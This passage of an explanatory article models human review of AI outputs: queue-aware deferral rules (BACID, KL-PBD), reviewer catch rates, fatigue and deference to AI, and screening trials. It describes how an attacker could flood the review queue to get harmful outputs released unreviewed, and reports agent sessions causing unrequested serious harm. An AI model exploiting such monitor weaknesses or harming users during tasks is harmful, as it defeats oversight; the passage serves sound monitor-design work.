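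Under the same assumptions, moving late outputs to the back of the queue is enough to cut the late share from 38% to about 3% and the miss rate from 63% to 42%, without extra staff or a better score. However, the 74 outputs a day that are still late wait about three and a half hours on average. If harm continues for as long as an output stays up, these waits can outweigh the gain, because the late harmful outputs would together circulate for about 17 hours a day before review, compared with 12 hours when late outputs keep their place. Moving late outputs to the back is therefore best when most of the harm happens at release.

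The operator can instead hold late outputs until a reviewer reaches them. At 95 deferrals an hour, the service would hold about 870 outputs a day past the deadline, about 58 of them harmful. Reviewers would stop about 46 of the 58, and the miss rate would return to 40%. But about 810 harmless outputs a day, roughly 18 for each additional harmful one stopped, would wait an average of 12 minutes past the deadline. At the usual load, the service would hold only 77 outputs a day, for less than 4 extra minutes on average.

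Whether that delay is acceptable depends on the kind of output, as does any choice of default at the deadline. Holding outputs also makes a shortage of reviewers visible, because users complain about delays, while a harmful output that goes out unreviewed may go unnoticed. But holding can't make up for a lasting shortage. If deferrals exceed review capacity for hours, as in the busy-period example, harmless outputs wait for hours too.

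### How much spare capacity to keep

A sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 120 reviews an hour. At 95 deferrals an hour, the late share would fall from 38% to 0.8%, and the service would miss about 45 fewer harmful outputs a day. At $20 an hour, the reviewer would cost $480 a day, or about $11 for each of those outputs.

A sixth reviewer is worth having even at the usual load of 83.3 deferrals an hour. Without time-outs, the extra reviewer could only have read more of band C, which didn't justify the cost. With a 10-minute deadline, the reviewer prevents about 4.5 missed harms a day, which is worth about $900 a day at the earlier price of $200 per missed harm.

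Large teams need proportionally less slack, because bursts in different parts of the traffic partly cancel out. A service ten times the size of the running example would receive 833 deferrals an hour. With 44 reviewers, its utilisation would be 95%, yet fewer than one deferral in 2,000 would wait more than 10 minutes. A team of five at the same utilisation is late on 38% of deferrals. The same effect explains how Facebook's simulated reviewers could be busy 96% of the time and still decide posts in about three minutes.

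*Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (2017) describes the usual staffing rule, which is to have enough reviewers to cover the average work, plus a margin proportional to the square root of that number. If the work quadruples, the margin only has to double to keep the chance of waiting roughly the same. The rule is also a reason not to split a team. Dividing five reviewers into separate queues for code, chemistry and other topics would leave some idle while outputs timed out in another queue, so specialists should take general work when their own queue is empty.

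Spare capacity, priority rules and hourly caps all have to be planned from a forecast, and a fixed threshold can still overload reviewers in busy periods and leave them idle in quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng propose a rule that also considers the current backlog when deciding whether to defer an output.

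## Deferral rules that respond to the backlog and learn from reviews

A fixed threshold sends the same outputs for review whether the reviewers are idle or have 200 outputs waiting. In the example with eight busy hours, the five reviewers receive 60 deferrals an hour in the quiet hours, which take up only 60% of their time. In the busy hours they receive 130 an hour, and the resulting queue makes 65% of the day's deferrals late. The operator can set a higher threshold for the busy hours, but this works only if those hours come when expected.

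A threshold that depends on the length of the queue accounts for the delay each deferral causes other outputs, without needing a forecast. The five reviewers together finish an output every 36 seconds on average, so while they are all busy, one more deferral delays every output behind it by about 36 seconds. If another 100 outputs join before the queue clears, the extra waiting adds up to about an hour. When a reviewer is free and few outputs are arriving, the same deferral causes almost no delay.

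Suppose the service in the running example uses this rule:

| State of the queue when an output arrives | Band A | Band B | Band C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer is free | defer | defer | defer |
| All reviewers are busy, fewer than 10 outputs waiting | defer | defer | release |
| 10 or more outputs waiting | defer | release | release |

In the busy hours, the reviewers would work almost without a break, yet only about 3% of band A and 1% of the deferred band B outputs would miss the 10-minute deadline, because the queue stops growing at about 10. Around 250 band B outputs a day would go out unreviewed, 8 of them harmful. In the quiet hours, the reviewers would also read about 580 outputs from band C and see 2 more harmful ones. The miss rate would be about 43%, compared with 79% for the fixed threshold and 46% for a threshold raised on a schedule.

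### BACID

The limits in that table are guesses. Lykouris and Weng derive such limits from a formula in BACID (Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay), a rule they designed for social media posts. The system first keeps or removes each new post based on its own estimate, and a later review can reverse that decision. Posts with the same features form a type. Each type has a lifetime, which is the number of periods during which people view a post of that type. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it.

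BACID first estimates the loss if nobody reviews the post. It takes the smaller of the expected costs per period of keeping and removing the post, r, and multiplies it by the post's lifetime, ℓ. Suppose text posts are harmful half the time, videos are harmful 95% of the time, and every wrong decision costs 1 per period. For a text post, keeping and removing have the same expected cost, so r is 0.5. For a video, removal is wrong only 5% of the time, so r is 0.05. If the lifetimes are equal, reviewing a text post is therefore worth ten times as much as reviewing a video, even though videos are harmful more often. A monitor that releases everything it doesn't send for review would instead use the expected cost of release, which is higher for videos.

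The rule then compares this loss with the number of posts of the same type already waiting, Q. It sends the post for review when

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

The constant β converts a loss into a number of waiting posts. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime. With two types that both have a lifetime of 1,800 periods, β is 1/60. The system then defers a text post when 15 or fewer text posts are waiting, and a video when at most one video is waiting.

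When a reviewer is free, BACID picks the post type with the largest product of queue length and reviewing speed, and gives the reviewer the oldest post of that type. This step doesn't use harm directly, but harm still affects the order because the types for which skipping review does the most harm can build up the longest queues.

The choice of β balances two losses. A higher β sends more posts for review, which reduces the loss from unreviewed posts, but it also lengthens the queues. By Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, the total time that posts spend waiting equals the queue length added up over all periods, so a limit on each queue also limits the loss from delay. Leaving out constants, the extra loss per period is at most about

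1/β + βKℓₘₐₓ

The first term covers unreviewed posts and the second covers waiting. With β at 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), both equal √(Kℓₘₐₓ).

Lykouris and Weng measure regret against an idealised system with the same reviewing capacity that reviews every post it admits immediately. They prove that BACID's average regret per period grows no faster than √(Kℓₘₐₓ), plus a term for the number of types. The bound holds even when arrivals and staffing vary and BACID has no forecast of either. It loosens if the idealised system may save up capacity over longer windows.

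They compare BACID with two extremes in a simple case where one post arrives in each period and a reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods. If the system never defers, it wastes all the review time, and its regret is at least half of r × ℓ. If it defers everything, the queue grows until posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone reviews them, and the regret is at least a sixth of r × ℓ. A fixed threshold can do as badly as one of these extremes, because every post may fall just on the wrong side of it. If lifetimes rise from 100 periods to 10,000, the regret of these rules can rise a hundredfold, while BACID's bound rises tenfold. No deterministic rule that stays the same over time can improve on BACID's rate of growth, because in one setting every such rule has a regret of at least √ℓₘₐₓ/6.

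BACID suits cases where harm accumulates until a review, such as when a harmful post stays up. If an output does all its damage at release, a review one minute after the deadline is worthless, but BACID's formula would still give it most of the value of an on-time review. An operator with a hard deadline should limit the queue to what the team can clear before the deadline, as in the table above.

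### A threshold for each queue length

Saketos and colleagues study a language model that answers questions with the help of a human expert. In each round, at most one query arrives, and the system either gives the model's answer or defers the query to the expert. They look for the rule that minimizes the total penalty for errors, reviews and waiting. That rule's decision depends on the model's confidence in its answer, the number of queries in the queue and, to some extent, the number of rounds left.

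If the system knew how often the model is right at each confidence level, the best rule would be to defer when

chance that the model is right < 1 − (cost of the review + cost of the added waiting) ÷ cost of an error

The added waiting includes the delay to later queries. It increases with the length of the queue, so the threshold falls and the system defers only answers that are more likely to be wrong. (A threshold on the chance of harm would rise instead.)

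In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each query in the queue. The expert finishes a query in 35% of rounds. Suppose the queue is empty and no more queries will come. A deferred query has a 65% chance of still being there in the next round, and if it is, it stays for an average of 1/0.35 rounds. The expected waiting penalty is therefore 0.65 × 0.03/0.35, or about 0.06. Adding the 0.25 for the review gives 0.31, so the threshold is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The threshold never exceeds this value, so an answer with a 70% chance of being right always goes to the user.

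The same calculation gives a threshold for each queue length. With three queries in the queue, the system should defer only answers with less than a 44% chance of being right, and with seven, only those with less than a 9% chance. At eight, the queue is full and the system can't defer anything. When more queries are to come, the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferral may delay those queries too.

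The best rule sometimes defers more confident answers and accepts less confident ones. This happened on some of the data, where the model was right more often at one confidence level than at the level above it, and the threshold fell between those two accuracy rates.

### Learning from partial and late labels

Both rules require knowledge that a new system lacks: how harmful each type of post is, or how often the model is right at each confidence level. The system has to learn this from reviews, but the feedback is selective, since only reviewed posts get labels, and those labels arrive late.

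If the system relies on the average of its reviews so far, one lucky early result can stop it from learning. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time at one confidence level, but the first answer reviewed is correct. The average is then 100%, so the system accepts later answers at that level without review and gets no labels to correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low instead, the system keeps sending answers for review, and the new labels correct it.

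KL-PBD, the learning rule that Saketos and colleagues propose, therefore errs on the safe side. For each confidence level, it uses the lowest accuracy q that is still compatible with the n reviews completed so far:

n × kl(observed accuracy, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T

Here T is the total number of rounds, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. KL-PBD then makes the decision that would be best if these low estimates were correct. The estimate is zero before the first review. With 100,000 rounds, ten correct answers out of ten raise it only to 25%, and it takes 39 out of 39 to raise it above 69%, the highest possible threshold. If the model is right 79% of the time, it may take about 600 reviews to pass that threshold.

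Late labels keep the estimate of the model's accuracy low for longer, because a deferred query counts only after its review. The queue limits the extra deferrals this causes, since each one lowers the threshold for accepting the next answer. Underestimating the model's accuracy can also lead the system to accept some answers that the best rule would defer, because it expects more demand for the expert later and saves reviews for then.

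In moderation, the system must also decide whether to keep or remove the posts that nobody reviews. Lykouris and Weng first consider a version of BACID that assumes the highest plausible benefit from each review, which has much the same effect as being pessimistic about the model. They construct a case where it fails. The system starts with full knowledge of text posts and none of videos. Text posts have lifetimes 96 times as long as those of videos, so the text queue is always longer and reviewers never reach a video. With no labels, the system keeps every video, although 95% are harmful. Reviewing one video would do little good in itself, but its label would improve the decision on thousands of later videos, and the rule doesn't account for that benefit.

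Their solution, OLBACID, adds a second queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. A post enters it when the labels so far don't show whether its type is harmful on average. The queue holds only one post at a time, and reviewers always take that post first. This guarantees labels for every uncertain type that keeps appearing, without using much reviewing time. If the system runs long enough, the regret again grows with the square root of the lifetime. They argue that this is better than reserving part of the team for labelling, which wastes reviewers' time when arrivals change.

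Real posts come in far too many types for separate queues. If each of 10,000 types has one post waiting, every queue looks short and the system keeps deferring posts. COLBACID, a third version, measures the backlog over groups of types with similar review times. It also estimates harm from a post's features, so a label for one type improves the estimates for similar ones. Its regret doesn't grow with the number of types, but in the worst case it grows with the two-thirds power of the lifetime instead of the square root.

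A monitor for rare harm would learn much more slowly than in these examples. At the earlier prices, the running example's service should defer an output when its chance of being harmful is above 0.5%. Suppose the service applies KL-PBD's formula over 30 days, or three million outputs, and ignores the queue. Band D has a harmful share of 0.02%, and about 4,300 reviews would be enough to rule out a share of 0.5%. Band C's share is 0.38%, which is much closer to 0.5%, so ruling it out would take about 100,000 reviews, and the team has spare time for only 12,000 in those 30 days. Each review of band C costs 25 cents more than the harm it prevents, so learning that the band isn't worth reviewing could cost $25,000.

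### Tests with language models

Saketos and colleagues tested KL-PBD on three question sets: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed with the chosen one. The researchers then simulated 100,000 queries for each pair of model and question set and repeated each simulation 100 times.

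KL-PBD was compared with five other rules. The first was the best rule if the score is taken at face value, so that 80% agreement means an 80% chance of being right. The second used the same assumption to set fixed limits on the queue. The third, the greedy rule, used the current averages, and the fourth learned its thresholds by trial and error. The fifth, KL-PBD+, was a less cautious version of KL-PBD.

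KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in all six tests, as little as a quarter of KL-PBD's. The original rule, which has the guarantee, therefore used more reviewing than these data required. The greedy rule failed in the way described above, and the trial-and-error method adapted too slowly to compete.

On the mathematics questions, taking the score at face value worked about as well as KL-PBD, because agreement among the answers was a reasonable guide to whether they were right. On MedMCQA, this approach had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. Below full agreement, the score was almost unrelated to whether an answer was right. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A system that takes the score at face value treats unanimous answers as certain to be right, so it never reviews them and never detects the errors. The gap in regret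 kept widening as the number of queries grew.

In further tests, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse than KL-PBD when reviews took time. They did not have this disadvantage when the expert finished each query before the next one arrived, because no queue could form.

The conditions in the simulations favour learning. The queries came from a fixed set, so nothing changed over time. An answer key replaced the expert, and wrong answers were common. The MedMCQA result is still a good reason for operators to check a score against labelled outputs before building a queue rule on it. An operator whose score is already well calibrated may gain little from learning online.

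### What low regret promises

The worst-case bound on KL-PBD's regret grows roughly with √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels and T the number of rounds. Ten times as many queries therefore make the bound only about three times as large, and the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. If the accuracy at every level is clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Saketos and colleagues prove that no learning rule can do much better in general.

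Saketos and colleagues measure regret against the best rule that faces the same queue, so their regret includes only the loss from having to learn. Lykouris and Weng measure BACID's regret against an idealised system that never keeps a post waiting, so some regret remains however much the real system learns.

Neither bound limits missed harm. In the running example, suppose a perfect rule sent the 2,400 highest-scoring outputs to review every day and none was late. If reviewers caught 80% of the harm sent to them, 39% of all harm would still be missed. The rule would have no regret, because the comparison rule uses the same fast score and reviewers and so misses the same harm.

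Small regret per output can also hide serious harm when volumes are large. If a missed harm is priced at $200 and the system produces 100,000 outputs a day, one cent of regret per output adds up to $1,000 a day, equal to five missed harms. A rare kind of attack that succeeds once a day adds only a fifth of a cent per output, so a system could miss every such attack and still have low regret. If the operator sets the price of a missed harm too low, the rule with the lowest cost lets more harm through.

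An operator who wants a cap on harm has to impose it separately, and the team may be too small to meet it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider a cap on the expected loss from tasks that no person reviews. The cap determines the minimum work that must go to reviewers, averaged over periods when the automated system is reliable and periods when it isn't. They prove that if this minimum exceeds the team's capacity, no rule can both keep the cap and prevent the queue from growing without limit. In the running example, cutting the share of harm in outputs not sent to review to 5% would take 55,000 reviews a day, which five reviewers couldn't do however the thresholds were set.

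If the required work is below capacity, the theorem guarantees only that some rule meets the cap with a finite average queue. A finite average queue is a much weaker condition than meeting a deadline. At 95 deferrals an hour, the team in the running example has a finite queue, but 38% of the deferrals are late.

### When reviewers make mistakes

BACID, KL-PBD and Wang and Rachev's rule all assume that reviewers are always right. Reviewer errors change the value of a review. If the expert in Saketos and colleagues' experiments were wrong 5% of the time on every kind of query, each deferral would add an average of 0.05 to the loss, and the highest possible threshold would fall from 0.69 to 0.64.

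Reviewers also mislabel some outputs, and the effect depends on whether they miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Suppose 5% of the outputs of some type are harmful and reviewers recognise only a tenth of those. Then only 0.5% of the reviewed outputs are labelled harmful. For a service that releases whatever nobody reviews, this is the right number for deciding whether to defer, because a review can prevent only the harm that the reviewer recognises. But it understates the danger tenfold. The system may correctly stop sending this type to review, and the operator will see no sign that the type needs better reviewers or should be blocked.

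False alarms do more damage to the deferral rule. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, band D appears to have a harmful share of about 1%, although the true share is 0.02%. The apparent share is above the 0.5% limit, so the system would keep deferring band D whenever the queue allowed, and most of the outputs blocked by those reviews would be harmless. As with calibration labels, a second check of everything marked harmful would prevent most of this.

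Some scheduling research has begun to model reviewers' weaknesses. *When AI Is Not Enough* (2025) studies radiologists who see an AI system's diagnosis before they read a scan. The diagnosis anchors their judgement, and they spend more time on scans the AI has misclassified. The paper's scheduling policy counts this extra time when ranking groups of patients, which can change their order, and an extension limits how long each group waits. The policy decides which scan comes next, but not what to defer. Wang and Rachev leave for later work the case where reviewers become slower or less accurate as the backlog grows. The threshold should then respond to the queue earlier than it does under their rule, because an additional deferral would also lower the quality of other reviews.

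### When the stream changes

KL-PBD assumes that queries keep coming from the same distribution. BACID allows the numbers of posts and reviewers to change, but assumes that the average harm of each type of post stays the same. Both assumptions can fail when developers update the monitored model or attackers change their methods.

A learning rule is most vulnerable to changes in accuracy among answers it has learned to accept without review. Suppose KL-PBD has learned from 600 reviews that answers at one confidence level are right 79% of the time, and it now accepts all of them. If a model update lowers their accuracy to 50%, no new labels will show the change.

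One remedy is to discard old reviews. The lowest plausible accuracy in KL-PBD's formula falls as n falls, so the system starts deferring again. It must then repeat the learning, which takes about 600 reviews for this level each time. Random audits of released outputs would also produce labels from the accepted levels.

Wang and Rachev instead let the threshold depend on the automated system's current reliability. When reliability drops, their rule sends more tasks to people if the added risk of automation outweighs the added congestion. It sends fewer as the backlog grows. The rule assumes that the system's current reliability is always known, which is hard to achieve in practice. Unlabeled data may reveal a change in the inputs, but it would not reveal a new kind of harm that gets ordinary scores.

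Their simulation has ten tasks a minute and five reviewers, and the cost of automated errors doubles during unreliable periods. The average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with a threshold that responded only to the backlog, and 26.05 with one that also responded to reliability. Responding to the backlog therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Responding to reliability as well did more for safety than for cost, lowering the rate of severe errors from 4.65% to 2.54%.

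The comparison with the fixed threshold is unfair because the threshold was so high that the five reviewers were idle almost all the time, with an average of only 0.22 tasks between them. Using the simulation's costs and the standard queue formulas, a fixed threshold that sent the riskiest 40% of tasks to review would cost about 24 a minute, less than the figure for the rule presented as optimal. (This assumes a capacity of six tasks a minute, from five reviewers at 1.2 each, although the paper gives 7.5.) When tasks arrive at a steady average rate, as they do here, a well-chosen fixed threshold may be hard to beat. The case for responding to the backlog is stronger when the load rises and falls, as in the example with busy hours.

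Attackers can also exploit a threshold that rises with the queue. In the running example, an attacker could prompt the service to produce 20 harmless outputs that all score in band A. In a quiet hour, these would keep the queue at ten or more outputs for about eight minutes, during which the service would release every band B output unreviewed. The attacker could request the harmful output during those minutes. An operator can make this harder by limiting how many places in the queue one user's outputs can take, and by holding that user's other suspicious outputs until the queue is shorter.

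## How well human reviewers catch harm, and how to share work among them

The 40% miss rate in the running example assumes that reviewers catch 80% of the harmful outputs they examine. In a large 2026 test, people approving an AI agent's commands caught a far smaller share of the harmful ones.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

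The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that can handle these approvals for the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes were unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught only 6, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch.

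The study has several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and people with more to lose might read more carefully. Testers who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. The counts cover only dangerous commands, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from them for either check.

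Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because a language model graded the harm and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but points out that auto mode would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

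### What a low catch rate does to the design

If the reviewers in the running example caught 13.6% of the harmful outputs they examined, they would stop about 20 of the 150 in bands A and B. The service would miss about 180 of the 200 harmful outputs, or 90%, even if nothing timed out. At the late-session rate of 5%, it would miss more than 190.

The best decision for each band would change too. At the earlier prices, blocking an average output in band A without review costs $16. Sending it to a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate costs about $36, because most of the harm gets through. The service would do better to block the whole band, including its 400 harmless outputs. Review is cheaper than blocking in band A only if reviewers catch more than about 63% of the harm. In band B, a review would prevent 91 cents of harm on average and cost $1, so the service should release those outputs without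 review.

These figures show how much the design depends on the catch rate, but 13.6% is not a good estimate for every review team. A moderator who spends three minutes on each suspicious output has a different job from a programmer who wants to get back to work, so an operator needs to measure the rate for its own reviewers and kinds of harm.

### Why people miss harmful outputs

One reason reviewers miss harm is that it is rare. Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target the target's prevalence. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1% prevalence. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this low-prevalence effect,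 and it is hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks.

Part of the problem may be that people who rarely find anything require stronger evidence before they report a target. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. In the standard model of detection, if that reviewer became strict enough to flag only 0.5% of harmless outputs, with the same ability to tell the two apart, they would catch only 56% of the harmful ones. In the running example, this would prevent about 46 false alarms a day but let through 36 more harmful outputs, which is worse overall when a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

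In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. In *No stone unturned*, participants turned virtual cubes to look for a letter on their sides. When targets were rare, participants missed more of them but did not search any faster when there was nothing to find. An operator therefore can't rely on reviewing time alone to detect the increase in misses.

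The fast score raises the share of harmful outputs among those reviewers see to 7.5%. Adding band C would lower that share to 1.8%. Reviewers would then see 180 harmful outputs a day instead of 150, but they would stop fewer than before if their catch rate fell from 80% to below 67%. Even with enough staff to read band C, an operator should test whether reading it makes reviewers worse at spotting harm in bands A and B.

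Repetition can also lead people to stop checking. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Time pressure has a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with AI agents, participants checked less when they were short of time, had little at stake or felt confident in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." Some stayed active in a long exchange without thinking about its content, so the number of clicks or messages is also a poor measure of how well someone checks.

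Faster reviews can still be worthwhile when a queue is overloaded. In the running example, 38% of deferred outputs miss the 10-minute deadline at 95 deferrals an hour. Cutting the average review from 3 minutes to 2.5 would reduce that share to under 1%. Reviewers would stop more harm than before unless the faster pace lowered their catch rate from 80% to below 50%. The operator could instead return to 83.3 deferrals an hour and keep the 3-minute reviews. Faster reviews would be better than that only if the catch rate stayed above about 77%.

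### Deference to the machine

People may also abandon a correct judgement because the AI disagrees. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the four blocks of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%, in that order.

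Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Only six of the 48 reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly. In the first block, people and AI together did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the last block, they did worse than people working without the AI. The same person can therefore reject good advice and accept bad advice.

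Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, which should protect them from its influence. As the AI got worse, their revised answers became significantly less accurate, but their first answers did not. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI, which may explain why answering independently first didn't help.

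The study was small, and the AI failed much more abruptly than most systems would. In the last block, the sound also came from a different recording than the picture, so it isn't clear whether the mismatch or the AI's failure caused the errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review, found other evidence that wrong AI suggestions lower doctors' accuracy, but much of it comes from single or small studies. The review also describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. A person working with a good automatic check won't necessarily do better than the check alone.

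### Testing the remedies

Reviewers may pay more attention when they are asked for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they might reject a safe plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch. Reviewing a plan also can't prevent harm if the agent later departs from it, so the system still has to check the riskiest actions.

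A clearer presentation can save time without making review more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. When participants were given a long list of steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. The time saved could shorten a queue, but the added confidence is a risk because reviewers who feel surer of a wrong decision are less likely to ask for a second opinion.

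Planted test cases measure the catch rate and can also make harm less rare in the queue. If the operator in the running example adds 100 known harmful cases a day to the 2,000 deferrals, the harmful share of the queue rises from 7.5% to about 12%. The extra work also raises the share of outputs that miss the deadline from about 4% to 9%, so the service gains only if the catch rate rises from 80% to more than about 84%.

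Adding ten test cases a day would have little effect on the queue and would provide about 300 measurements a month, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points. However, harm would still seem almost as rare to reviewers. The cases have to look like real outputs, or reviewers will learn to recognise them.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* names two more remedies in its title. False feedback would be awkward in a workplace, because reviewers who discover their manager has misled them may stop trusting accurate feedback too. Planted cases let an operator tell reviewers truthfully what they missed.

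### A trial in which the AI decided how much reading each scan got

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that radiologists and a fast AI score can work well together. The national programme normally has two radiologists read every scan. In the trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which AI determined the number of readers. In the second group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10, about 7% of the total, went to two. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas of the image.

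In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for cancers that the screening had missed and that were diagnosed later. The number of these interval cancers is an approximate measure of how many cancers the screening missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
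| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same false-positive rate. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end of that range is within the trial's limit of 20% more.

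Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is reassuring. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

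The researchers told radiologists the risk scores so that they would look harder where cancer was more common and raise fewer false alarms where it was rare. According to an earlier report on the trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, previous studies found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers in the group with the highest scores. If the same was true here, radiologists found cancer in about 8% of the scans with two readers and in fewer than 0.1% of those with one.

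Radiologists had instructions to recall women whose scans the AI scored in roughly the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. They also examined each image before turning on the AI's marks. Overruling the AI and examining the images first may both have helped, but the trial tested the whole procedure and can't separate their effects from that of the second reader.

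The result doesn't contradict the heart-sound study, because the Swedish trial didn't test what happens when the AI breaks down. The radiologists were also specialists, most of whom read thousands of scans a year, and the tumours weren't designed to evade them. Most importantly for a monitor, at least one person read every scan, whereas the service in the running example releases 98% of its outputs without any review.

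Other screening studies tested different ways of dividing the work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and the radiologist and AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review averages the results of three prospective studies but includes a warning against using that average, because the studies addressed different questions.

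A monitor can also vary the number of reviewers. If the first reviewer catches 80% of the harm in band A and raises no false alarms, they approve 420 outputs, of which 20 (4.8%) are harmful, a higher share than in band B. Reviewing those outputs a second time stops more harm than spending the same time on first reviews of band B if the second reviewer catches more than 56% of what the first one missed. At best, moving 420 reviews this way would stop about five more harmful outputs a day. If both reviewers tended to miss the same things, it would stop fewer than now.

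### Matching outputs to reviewers with limited time

Reviewers have different strengths, and even the best one can't read everything. Suppose Ana catches 95% of harmful code and 90% of harmful chemistry answers, while Ben catches 90% and 50%. One output of each kind arrives, and each reviewer has time for one. If Ana takes the code because she is better at it, Ben gets the chemistry answer, and their catch rates add up to 145%. If they swap, the rates add up to 180%. Ana should therefore take the chemistry answer, where her advantage over Ben is 40 percentage points, compared with 5 for code.

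*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that makes this choice for a whole team. A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraudulent. A second model uses the case's features and the reviewer's identity to predict how likely each reviewer is to be right about it. The second model learns from the whole team's decisions together, so it needs only one reviewer's decision and the true label for each training case. A constraint-programming solver then searches for the assignment with the best expected result within each reviewer's limit for the period. Both models give more weight to the more serious kind of error.

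The tests used bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, and nine simulated fraud analysts. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among the analysts and the classifier. Across six combinations of alert rate and error costs, DeCCaF lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, which is roughly its advantage over an earlier method that sends each case to the highest-ranked expert who still has time. The reported costs imply an average saving of about 13% over random assignment.

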